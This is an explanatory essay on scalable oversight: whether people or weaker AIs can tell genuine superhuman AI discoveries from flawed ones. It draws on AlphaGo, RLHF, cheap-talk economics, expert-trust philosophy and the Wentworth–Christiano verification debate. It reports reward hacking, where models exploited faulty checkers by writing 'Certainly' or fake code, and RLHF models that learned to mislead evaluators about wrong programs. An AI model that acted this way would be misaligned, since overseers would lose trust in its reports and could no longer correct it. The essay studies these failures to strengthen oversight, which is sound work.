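# Whether overseers can recognise superhuman AI discoveries as improvements

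## What an overseer has to judge

AI systems now produce proofs, designs, research results and strategies that the people who receive them could not have produced themselves. Someone has to decide whether each one is better than what existed before, and the system's output may draw on more knowledge of the subject than that person has. Researchers have studied this problem since the mid-2010s, mostly under the name "scalable oversight". A famous example comes from the board game Go.

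In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it left a group of its stones and played in a largely open area on the right of the board. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee left the room, came back, and thought for nearly fifteen minutes before he replied. Even Fan Hui, the European champion, who had played against the program for months, found the move odd for about ten seconds before he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board.

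After the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, reported that by AlphaGo's data a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. This number measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was, since blunders are unlikely too. Silver (2016) describes separate networks inside the program: a policy network, which began by learning to predict the moves of human experts, and a value network, which estimates who will win.

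In the same match, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had odds of 1 in 10,000 of being played, and it turned the game his way. Later in that game AlphaGo played some strange moves that lost points, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report. An early AlphaGo move in game five also looked wrong, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was an error or a new idea.

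Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won. This doesn't establish that the move was good, because a player can win despite a bad move, and the professional An Younggil thought the lead changed hands several times before the end of the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence. It published an analysis by KataGo, a later Go program, which would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move, though accepting this evidence requires trusting a second program.

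Suppose a human referee could have vetoed AlphaGo's moves. Vetoing every move that looked wrong would have blocked move 37, which was good, along with the moves that lost points in game four, while deferring to the program would have allowed them all. Neither policy requires the referee to tell good strange moves from bad ones when the decision is due, which is the ability in question here.

### The terms

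The *overseer* is the person, group or weaker AI that must accept or reject a more capable system's output. A *standard* is the rule or aim used to judge whether one output is better than another. A *genuine improvement* is an output that is better by the standard the overseer means to apply, whether or not it looks better. In Go, the standard is winning. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would give up points to make a lead safer. Spectators who were counting points mistook these moves for errors.

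An overseer can go wrong in two ways. *Wrong acceptance* means taking a flawed output for an improvement. *Wrong rejection* means turning down a genuine one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{flawed}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{genuine})$$

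Neither the wrong-acceptance rate nor the wrong-rejection rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects everything never makes a wrong acceptance. Even when both rates are good, they can mislead if genuine improvements are rare. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are genuine improvements, an overseer with a wrong-acceptance rate of 10% and a wrong-rejection rate of 20% accepts 80 of the genuine improvements and 90 of the 900 flawed outputs. More than half of the accepted outputs are then flawed.

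### Using an output, and training on it

Overseers judge AI outputs in two different situations. In the first, they decide whether to use a particular output, such as whether to run a program, publish a proof or follow a plan. A mistake means either suffering the harm of a bad output or missing the benefit of a good one. The overseer can take time and consult other people, and a mistake does not change what the system produces next.

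The other occasion is training. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The system therefore learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly approves.

How much harm this does depends on the pattern of the mistakes, and random ones turn out to be surprisingly cheap. Let $r^*$ be the correct reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let $\tilde{r}$ be the reward the judge actually gives. If the errors depend on nothing except $r^*$, then

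$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Common training methods compare each output with other attempts at the same problem, so the constant $\rho^+$ drops out, leaving the true signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. While $J$ is above zero, the system should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, so the theory does not account for every result.

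Errors that follow a pattern, however, can stall or ruin training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfectly accurate checker and added specific faults to it. One faulty checker gave full marks to any response that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and mostly still worked out the sums, but their accuracy levelled off early (at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi) because wrong answers containing the word also got full marks. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like program code, followed by an arbitrary number in place of the program's output. Their accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the accurate checker.

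This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting faults in the measure or the judge instead of doing the task. The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of it, because a model rarely triggers the fault until training teaches it to write "python" every time.

Wrong rejections did much less damage in these experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and then learned the arithmetic, with some delay. This is only limited reassurance, because the models could change the format and keep the right answer. A system whose best ideas are exactly the ones its overseer cannot follow can't adapt in this way, and an overseer who rejects whatever seems strange would train it to stop having those ideas.

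### Feedback from people and from AIs

Most training of this sort on open-ended tasks starts from human opinion. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that RLHF is very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example of a case where evaluators can't is a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

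The ratings record what people approve of, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a model can exploit any difference between that and what is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators judged a model's programs wrongly 31.3% of the time before RLHF and 45.7% of the time after it. Approval of the model's work rose without a matching rise in correctness. A model trained against a more faithful reward in the same study misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the fault lay largely in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

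Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model as the evaluator. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version from 2022, people write principles and an AI judges outputs by them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the method with showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. The principles save a great deal of human labour, but the AI judge still has to be able to recognise a good output.

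There is evidence that AI judges get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers come from stronger models or the problems are harder, which is where an overseer would most need them. Gupta and Joshi report on a model that judged answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Adding more judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine frontier models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

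Jan Leike, who co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing when models can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

### What the overseer can check

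An overseer can judge some outputs by their observable results, without understanding how the system arrived at them. For example, a laboratory can check the protein shapes predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold against measurements, and engineers can test whether a new chip design runs faster.

Other outputs can be checked by proof, which can settle a claim about infinitely many cases where observation cannot. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, found a new way to multiply matrices, and anyone can use algebra to confirm that such a method gives the right product. The outputs of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove formal mathematical statements, also belong in this category.

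The remaining outputs can be neither tested by observation nor proved correct before a decision is due, such as a research agenda, a long-term strategy, or a judgement that a new system is safe to release. Whether an output belongs in this group depends partly on the deadline. Hassabis describes an AI "co-scientist" that arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance which researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. Because those experiments existed, the overseers could see at once that the hypothesis was sound. If the AI had proposed it first, with a funding decision due that month, they would have had only an interesting proposal and their own opinion of it. The commentators on Move 37 were in a similar position when it was played, but about three hours later they could judge the move by the result of the game.

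### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* now refers to methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task. Dario Amodei and co-authors used the term in 2016 for a different problem, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines as how to use limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training AI. For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants a result that would satisfy someone who inspected the room for hours. The owner is able to judge the room but doesn't have time to inspect it for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Hiding the dirt under a rug then scores as well as removing it.

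In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) shifted the emphasis to the overseer's ability. They ask how people can use labels, rewards or written critiques to supervise a system that may be better than they are at most of what a task requires. More time may not help such an overseer. Some later work leaves humans out of the definition of scalable oversight. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Two of the best-known proposals are debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge, and amplification, in which AI helpers answer parts of a question for the overseer.

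Human review is still scarce. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm it long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its AI was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, where "leading" means completing most of a task end to end while a person supervises and approves. A person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, so the evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

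Many of those experiments need a way to express how much a method helps, and a common one is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. They train a small model on correct answers and record its accuracy as the "weak" performance. The small model then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model learns from those labels; its accuracy is the "weak-to-strong" performance. Last, they train the larger model on correct answers to find the "strong ceiling". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the formula:

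$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after learning from the small one's labels, and the ceiling is 90%. Then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so half of the gap has closed. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. PGR is noisy when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the large model's score would change PGR by 0.5.

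PGR also depends on *ground truth*, the correct answers that the experimenter knows and hides from the judge. Burns and colleagues had these answers for their chess puzzles and language tests, but note that nobody will have them for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate.

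## Agreeing on the aim and the standard of improvement

The rules of Go define winning, so AlphaGo and its opponents had the same standard for a better move. Most people who ask an AI for an improvement have no such rules. A company that asks for a better battery may get a design that stores more energy but charges more slowly. The design is an improvement only if the extra energy matters more to the company than the lost charging speed, and the company may never have decided whether it does.

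An overseer can write a standard as a function $V$ that scores each output, so that a new design is better than an old one when $V(\text{new}) > V(\text{old})$. If a new battery beats the old one on every criterion, the overseer does not need to decide how much each criterion counts, since any sensible weighting gives the same answer. Otherwise, "better" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights. The AI's claim that a design is better is useful to the overseer only if the AI ranks designs in the same order as the overseer's $V$.

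Three kinds of gap can remain even when the standard is carefully chosen. In a *knowledge gap*, the AI has the same aim and standard as the company but knows more, for example that the new electrolyte will last twenty years. In an *aim gap*, the AI has a different aim. For example, training may have taught it to get its designs approved, whether or not the batteries last. In a *standard gap*, the discovery calls the existing standard into question, as when the AI's research suggests that the industry's usual durability test measures the wrong property.

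An overseer who mistakes one gap for another may pick the wrong remedy. Further explanation from the AI can narrow a knowledge gap, but if the AI's aims differ from the overseer's, more explanation also gives it more chances to mislead. The claim "this design is better, though you can't yet see why" sounds the same in all three cases.

### An adviser with a different aim

Economists have worked out exactly how much an uninformed party can learn from a biased adviser in a simple case. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Let the sender be the AI and the receiver the overseer. In the usual worked example, the quality of a discovery is a number $t$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the AI knows $t$. After hearing the AI's message,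 the overseer chooses an action $a$, such as how much to invest in the discovery, and the payoffs are

$$U_{\text{overseer}} = -(a-t)^2, \qquad U_{\text{AI}} = -(a-t-b)^2$$

The overseer does best by investing $t$, while the AI does best if the overseer invests $t+b$, where $b$ is the bias. With $b = 0.05$, the AI favours investing slightly more in every discovery than a fully informed overseer would.

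Even this small bias rules out exact reports. If the overseer believed every number, the AI would add 0.05 to each. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the AI a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the overseer can learn only which of several intervals $t$ lies in from the message.

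The cuts between the intervals, $t_1, t_2$ and so on, follow from two conditions. When the overseer learns only the interval, the best action is its midpoint. And an AI whose discovery lies exactly on a cut $t_i$ must do equally well with the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above, or discoveries near the cut would switch messages. Its favourite action, $t_i + b$, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

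$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. For $N$ intervals to fit between 0 and 1, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. With $b = 0.05$, three intervals fit (0.6) and four do not (1.2). The AI can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages, with cuts near 0.13 and 0.47. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, even two intervals do not fit, and the message tells the overseer nothing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an everyday version: an employer who asks job applicants how good they are will hear from all of them that they are good.

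The intervals are widest at the top of the scale. With a bias of 0.05, the most favourable message covers every result from 0.47 to 1, so the adviser describes a decent result and a historic breakthrough in the same way. The least favourable message is far more precise, because an adviser that tends to oversell is believable when it reports a poor result.

Three messages still cut the overseer's expected squared error to 0.016, from 0.083 with no message. If the overseer simply let the AI choose the investment, the error would be even lower, at $b^2$, or 0.0025. But the case for deferring to a slightly biased AI depends on the overseer knowing that the bias is slight. With a bias of 0.5, deferring would produce an error of 0.25, three times the error from ignoring the AI. In the model, the overseer knows $b$ exactly, but nobody has such a number for a real AI system.

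The model also assumes one adviser, one message and one quantity. An AI that oversells everything equally might still credibly rank two discoveries, since placing one higher means placing the other lower. The most important assumption here is that the overseer cannot check the claim. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), a set of lecture notes, stresses that neither party's payoff depends on the message itself. A false message therefore lowers the AI's payoff only if it leads the overseer to take an action that is worse for the AI.

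An AI's upward bias need not prevent communication if the overseer can check its claims. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the AI can either attach proof of its discovery's quality $t$ or stay silent, and the overseer at first treats silence as average quality, 0.5. An AI with a discovery above 0.5 would then rather show the proof. Silence now indicates a discovery below 0.5, so the overseer lowers the estimate to 0.25 or less, which gives AIs with the better discoveries in that group a reason to show proof too. The process continues until silence indicates the worst possible quality. In this example the overseer learns everything however large the bias is, whereas with uncheckable claims a bias of 0.25 was enough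 to prevent all communication.

This works only if the AI has proof to show and the overseer knows it does. If the AI has no proof yet of a genuine breakthrough, an overseer who takes its silence as a bad sign will wrongly reject the breakthrough.

### An adviser who knows more

Sobel and Crawford's adviser always knows the truth. In practice, an overseer also has to decide whether the AI is competent, even if their aims match. The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked the human version of this question in *Experts*: how can a novice justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use.

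The most useful evidence may be the experts' track records. A novice can sometimes judge these without knowing the subject, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. Goldman's example is a prediction that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130. Most people now could only guess whether it is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right must have knowledge that other people lack, particularly when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine.

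A novice often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. An overseer can test an AI many times, but only on questions whose answers someone can find out, and the claim that matters may be of a different kind. An AI whose aim differs from the overseer's could also have a perfect record on every question that people check.

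A novice can also listen to the experts' arguments, but won't be able to judge most of the premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests using the arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, and the novice can notice this without following the details. Proposals for AI debate also rely on this method. But a practised speaker can reply fluently to every objection and still be wrong, and telling a real rebuttal from an empty one takes some knowledge of the field.

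Agreement among experts seems like stronger evidence than it often is. Let $X$ stand for "the first expert accepts the claim", $Y$ for "the second expert accepts it", and $H$ for "the claim is true". The strength of the evidence from both experts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If a second, equally reliable expert judges independently and also approves, the factor rises to 16. But if the second expert goes along with the first 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the second approval provides no further evidence and the factor stays at 4. Goldman compares such experts to followers of a guru, who add nothing to the guru's word however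 many of them there are. Copies of one AI model likewise add almost nothing to each other's approval, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Credentials and ratings are also evidence, but they largely show that established experts agree with the person they certify, so they are only as reliable as the certifiers. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health profession, which had many credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise.

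The last kind is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies might have sponsored more promising drugs, but even a reader who knows no oncology can see that the difference is a reason for caution. This evidence fails when everyone in a field has the same bias, since there is no unbiased rival to compare them with. An AI also has no sponsor or personal finances to look up, so the overseer has to infer its likely biases from how developers trained it.

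Goldman calls the outcome for a novice who hears from two rival experts "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". An overseer of AI may be worse off, because if only one system can produce a discovery, there may be no opposing expert to expose the discovery's weak points.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Track records help most in fields where anyone can see a failure. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such fields "obvious". Planes rarely crash, so outsiders have reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. A field is "subtle" if it has no test whose result an outsider can judge. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works, so outsiders can trust the physicists through the engineers.

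A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. New tests can change a field's position. Nguyen suggests that number theory is subtle, because an outsider can't tell a good proof from machine-generated garbage. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, now let outsiders check whether a proof is correct, though mathematicians may also want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true.

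The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are of no use to the people who need them, because only another expert could recognise one. Nguyen answers that most people who seek advice are neither complete novices nor complete experts. A student's adviser may keep raising arguments that the student had not thought of but, after consideration, finds better than the old ones. The student relies on their own judgement throughout and still has good reason to think the adviser knows more. A competent overseer might recognise a superior AI in the same way.

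This works only if the overseer's judgement is mostly sound to begin with. Nguyen points out that people with badly flawed moral views will pick advisers who share the flaws, then become more confident when those advisers agree with them. If no outside result can correct them, they are in what Nguyen calls a "runaway echo chamber", which Nguyen stresses can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Training an AI on its overseer's approval could make this worse, because the overseer would be creating an agreeable adviser instead of just choosing one.

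Even overseers with sound judgement may be unable to convince each other. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher said that people can judge a weather forecaster by looking outside and a cobbler by how long the shoes last. Nothing similar would settle whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is more reliable about ethics. People would have to use their own moral judgements, which differ. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes McGrath's requirement of an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". If an AI proposed a health policy and called it fairer than the existing one, a committee whose members disagreed about fairness would have no such check.

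Sherman objects that the lack of a check doesn't make all moral opinions equally credible. One side may depend on false beliefs, or on beliefs that happen to serve its interests. McGrath has accepted, for example, that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgement. McGrath also told Pierson and Gibert that the contrast with other fields is a matter of degree, since social unrest, for example, is some evidence of injustice. According to Phillips's (2020) review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, the book's working hypothesis is that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge. Overseers can therefore assess moral advice to some extent, but they can more easily find reasons to distrust an adviser than certify one as reliable.

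### When a discovery changes the standard

Some discoveries look like failures by the standards of their time. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that supporters of rival scientific frameworks, or "paradigms", disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Newton's theory of gravity described how strongly bodies attract each other but gave no mechanism for the attraction. Many of his contemporaries rejected it because they thought a theory of motion had to supply one. Once physicists accepted the theory, most stopped asking for a mechanism.

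Kuhn did not conclude that scientists choose theories arbitrarily. In a later essay, he listed values that scientists keep when theories change, including accuracy, consistency and simplicity, but noted that they apply and weigh these values differently. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, so an overseer in 1543 who accepted only gains in accuracy would have rejected it.

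Suppose an AI presents a theory that does badly on the accepted tests, and argues that the tests are at fault. It might be right, as Newton was, or it might be making excuses for a bad theory. An overseer could reasonably check whether the theory also succeeds at something the old standard values. Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets, which his critics cared about too. If the new standard does nothing except raise the score of the AI's own work, the overseer should be suspicious. Copernicus's theory would have failed this test in 1543, so the test can still lead to wrong rejections.

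### What people endorse now, or would endorse if they knew more

People's standards change as they learn, so an overseer has to decide which version to use. In the essay *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Milk is the better drink by the standard he endorses now, but clear fluids are better by the standard he would endorse if he knew this.

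Informed endorsement seems clearly right for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how to do so. It also allows for moral progress. McGrath mentions that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the treatment of women. An overseer who judged proposals by the majority views of the time would have rejected some of Bentham's and Mill's best ideas.

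Nobody can observe what people would endorse if they knew more, so someone has to predict it. If the AI makes the prediction, it is in effect judging its own work. There may also be no single answer. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may be unable to reach one viewpoint from which to compare all the lives open to them, because living one kind of life changes how they see the others. An overseer can instead ask people what they endorse now and record the answer before the AI presents anything. Present endorsement has the serious fault of preserving people's mistakes, but it is much harder for the AI to change afterwards.

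Overseers could also wait until they have learned more and see whether they change their minds. McGrath suggests that if one person has repeatedly come to share another's moral views after reflection, experience or discussion, it may become reasonable to give the other's judgement more weight in new disagreements. Under Goldman's ratio, such changes of mind are good evidence only if the overseer is more likely to come to agree with the AI when it is right than when it is wrong. A sufficiently persuasive AI could convince the overseer in both cases. RLHF has already made a model's wrong programs more convincing to human evaluators, so a change of mind after independent reading or a trial should count for more than one after a long conversation with the AI.

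It seems safer to judge outputs by the standard people endorse now, and to treat any change to that standard as a separate proposal that needs its own evidence, preferably from sources the AI does not control. This will delay some improvements, but the delay matters less when the overseer can reconsider the output before the opportunity has passed.

### Questions to settle in advance

An overseer who answers these questions before seeing an output will find it harder to adjust the standard to fit whatever the AI presents:

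- What should the output achieve, and how much of one desirable quality is worth giving up for another?
- Who decides if the overseers disagree about values?
- What did the AI's training reward, and in which direction might that bias its claims?
- Which claims can someone check, and what will the overseer conclude if the AI offers no evidence for them?
- How closely do the questions in the AI's track record resemble this one?
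- If other experts or AIs agree with the system, would they have disagreed if it were wrong?
- What evidence would justify changing the standard, and who other than the AI can supply it?

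## When checking is easier than producing

An overseer who has chosen a standard still has to apply it to work they could not have done themselves. Most oversight proposals rely on the idea that judging a solution is easier than finding one. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, have defended this idea for years. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike calls it a common theme of scalable oversight methods.

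Leike's essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) used the idea that checking is easier than producing to support OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). If people can judge this research reliably, they don't have to do it all themselves. Most of Leike's evidence comes from ordinary life. Football fans can tell which side is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend much less effort judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and if those judgements were worthless, promotions and firings would be random.

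Leike also gives figures for peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong.

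Leike acknowledges that checking is not always easier than producing. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in a pill without laboratory equipment, and that market is often full of low-quality products. Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, even a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. The fact that this would be bad is not evidence that judging is easier.

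### The analogy with NP

Computer science has a precise version of the claim. One example is the problem of deciding whether any setting of 50 switches meets every condition on a list, where a condition might be "switch 3 is on or switch 17 is off". Anyone who has a setting can check it by going through the list once. Finding one by trial and error could mean trying $2^{50}$ settings, about a quadrillion.

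The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Formally, a problem $L$ is in NP if there is a checking program $V$ such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a certificate } w \text{ with } V(x,w)=1$$

where the length of $w$ and the running time of $V$ grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve within such a time limit without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, so that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved it.

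The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that the definition of NP already requires checking to be easy. The analogy therefore shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems with easy checks. Wentworth's example from outside NP is that writing a program that halts (eventually stops) is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. For any proposed method, a programmer could write a program that runs the method on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

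### What buyers fail to notice

Wentworth thinks that most practical problems also lack easy checks. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the example of a portable air conditioner that was the top-rated new one on Amazon, averaging 4.7 stars out of 5. It draws in room air, cools some of it and blows the rest, now hot, out of the window through a single hose. Warm air then leaks into the house to replace the expelled air. A second hose, which draws in outdoor air to carry the heat away, avoids most of this. Buyers could feel the cool air in front of the machine and were satisfied. Only 4 of 104 reviews gave it one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the leak.

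Christiano answered that a single hose probably reduced efficiency by 25–30%, a loss many buyers might accept for the convenience. Wentworth then ran a test, which *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) describes. Wentworth had predicted that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50%, and Christiano had predicted 33–43%. The actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

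However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so this was a poor measure of the machine's effect. One hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, compared with its temperature when the machine was off. Wentworth chose this comparison after seeing the data and warns readers to be suspicious of it.

The dispute is better evidence than the original reviews of how hard checking can be. Two capable people knew which flaw to look for, and a planned experiment with thermometers around the room still didn't settle how much it mattered. But the machine did cool the room with one hose, so buyers who only wanted a cooler room had some reason to be pleased.

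Official tests can miss the flaw too. According to the discussion under *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, the US Department of Energy's rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so leaking air hardly mattered.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the argument to delegation in general. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app needs to know that the code does what they want and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can help, but the customer first has to specify exactly what they want in a formal language, which Wentworth thinks takes at least as much work as writing the code. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know what to ask for or what to pay attention to.

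### Checking only the case in hand

An overseer doesn't need a method that works on every possible program. Christiano makes this point in a reply to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* and compares the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the overseer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, an overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

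The overseer can also require the AI to supply a way to check its output. Suppose a program repeats a step as long as a counter is above zero, and each repetition lowers the counter by one. If the AI points this out, the overseer can see that the program must halt, since a whole number can't keep falling without reaching zero. In the notation of NP, the AI supplies the certificate $w$ with its answer, and the overseer only has to run $V$.

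This policy makes overseers reject more real improvements. A referee who demanded a short, convincing explanation for every Go move would probably have vetoed move 37, because AlphaGo could provide only its estimate of who would win. The policy also works only if overseers notice when they don't understand something. Wentworth points out that an adversary will look for outputs that seem clear to the overseer but are not.

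Christiano answers that someone else can then point out the flaw, which is much easier to confirm than to find. For example, contestants in the Underhanded C Contest write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. After looking at some of the results, Christiano thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples to Christiano's claim, because a flaw that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise as a flaw.

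Christiano has a good response to this for software, because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by attacking the system. Proposals for AI critics and debaters depend on flaws being easy to confirm in this way, but it is less clear that flaws can be confirmed so easily in fields where nobody can demonstrate them.

### Confirming that nothing is missing

A single example is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none means ruling out every possible bug. Let $F(x,f)$ mean that $f$ is a serious flaw in output $x$. Then

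$$x \text{ is flawed} \iff \exists f\; F(x,f), \qquad x \text{ is sound} \iff \forall f\; \neg F(x,f)$$

Finding a flaw proves that an output is flawed, but there may be no short proof that an output is sound. Computer scientists call a problem co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. A commenter on Wentworth's post says the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages is closer to co-NP than to NP. A formal proof can sometimes rule out a kind of flaw for every input, but only if someone thought to specify that kind of flaw.

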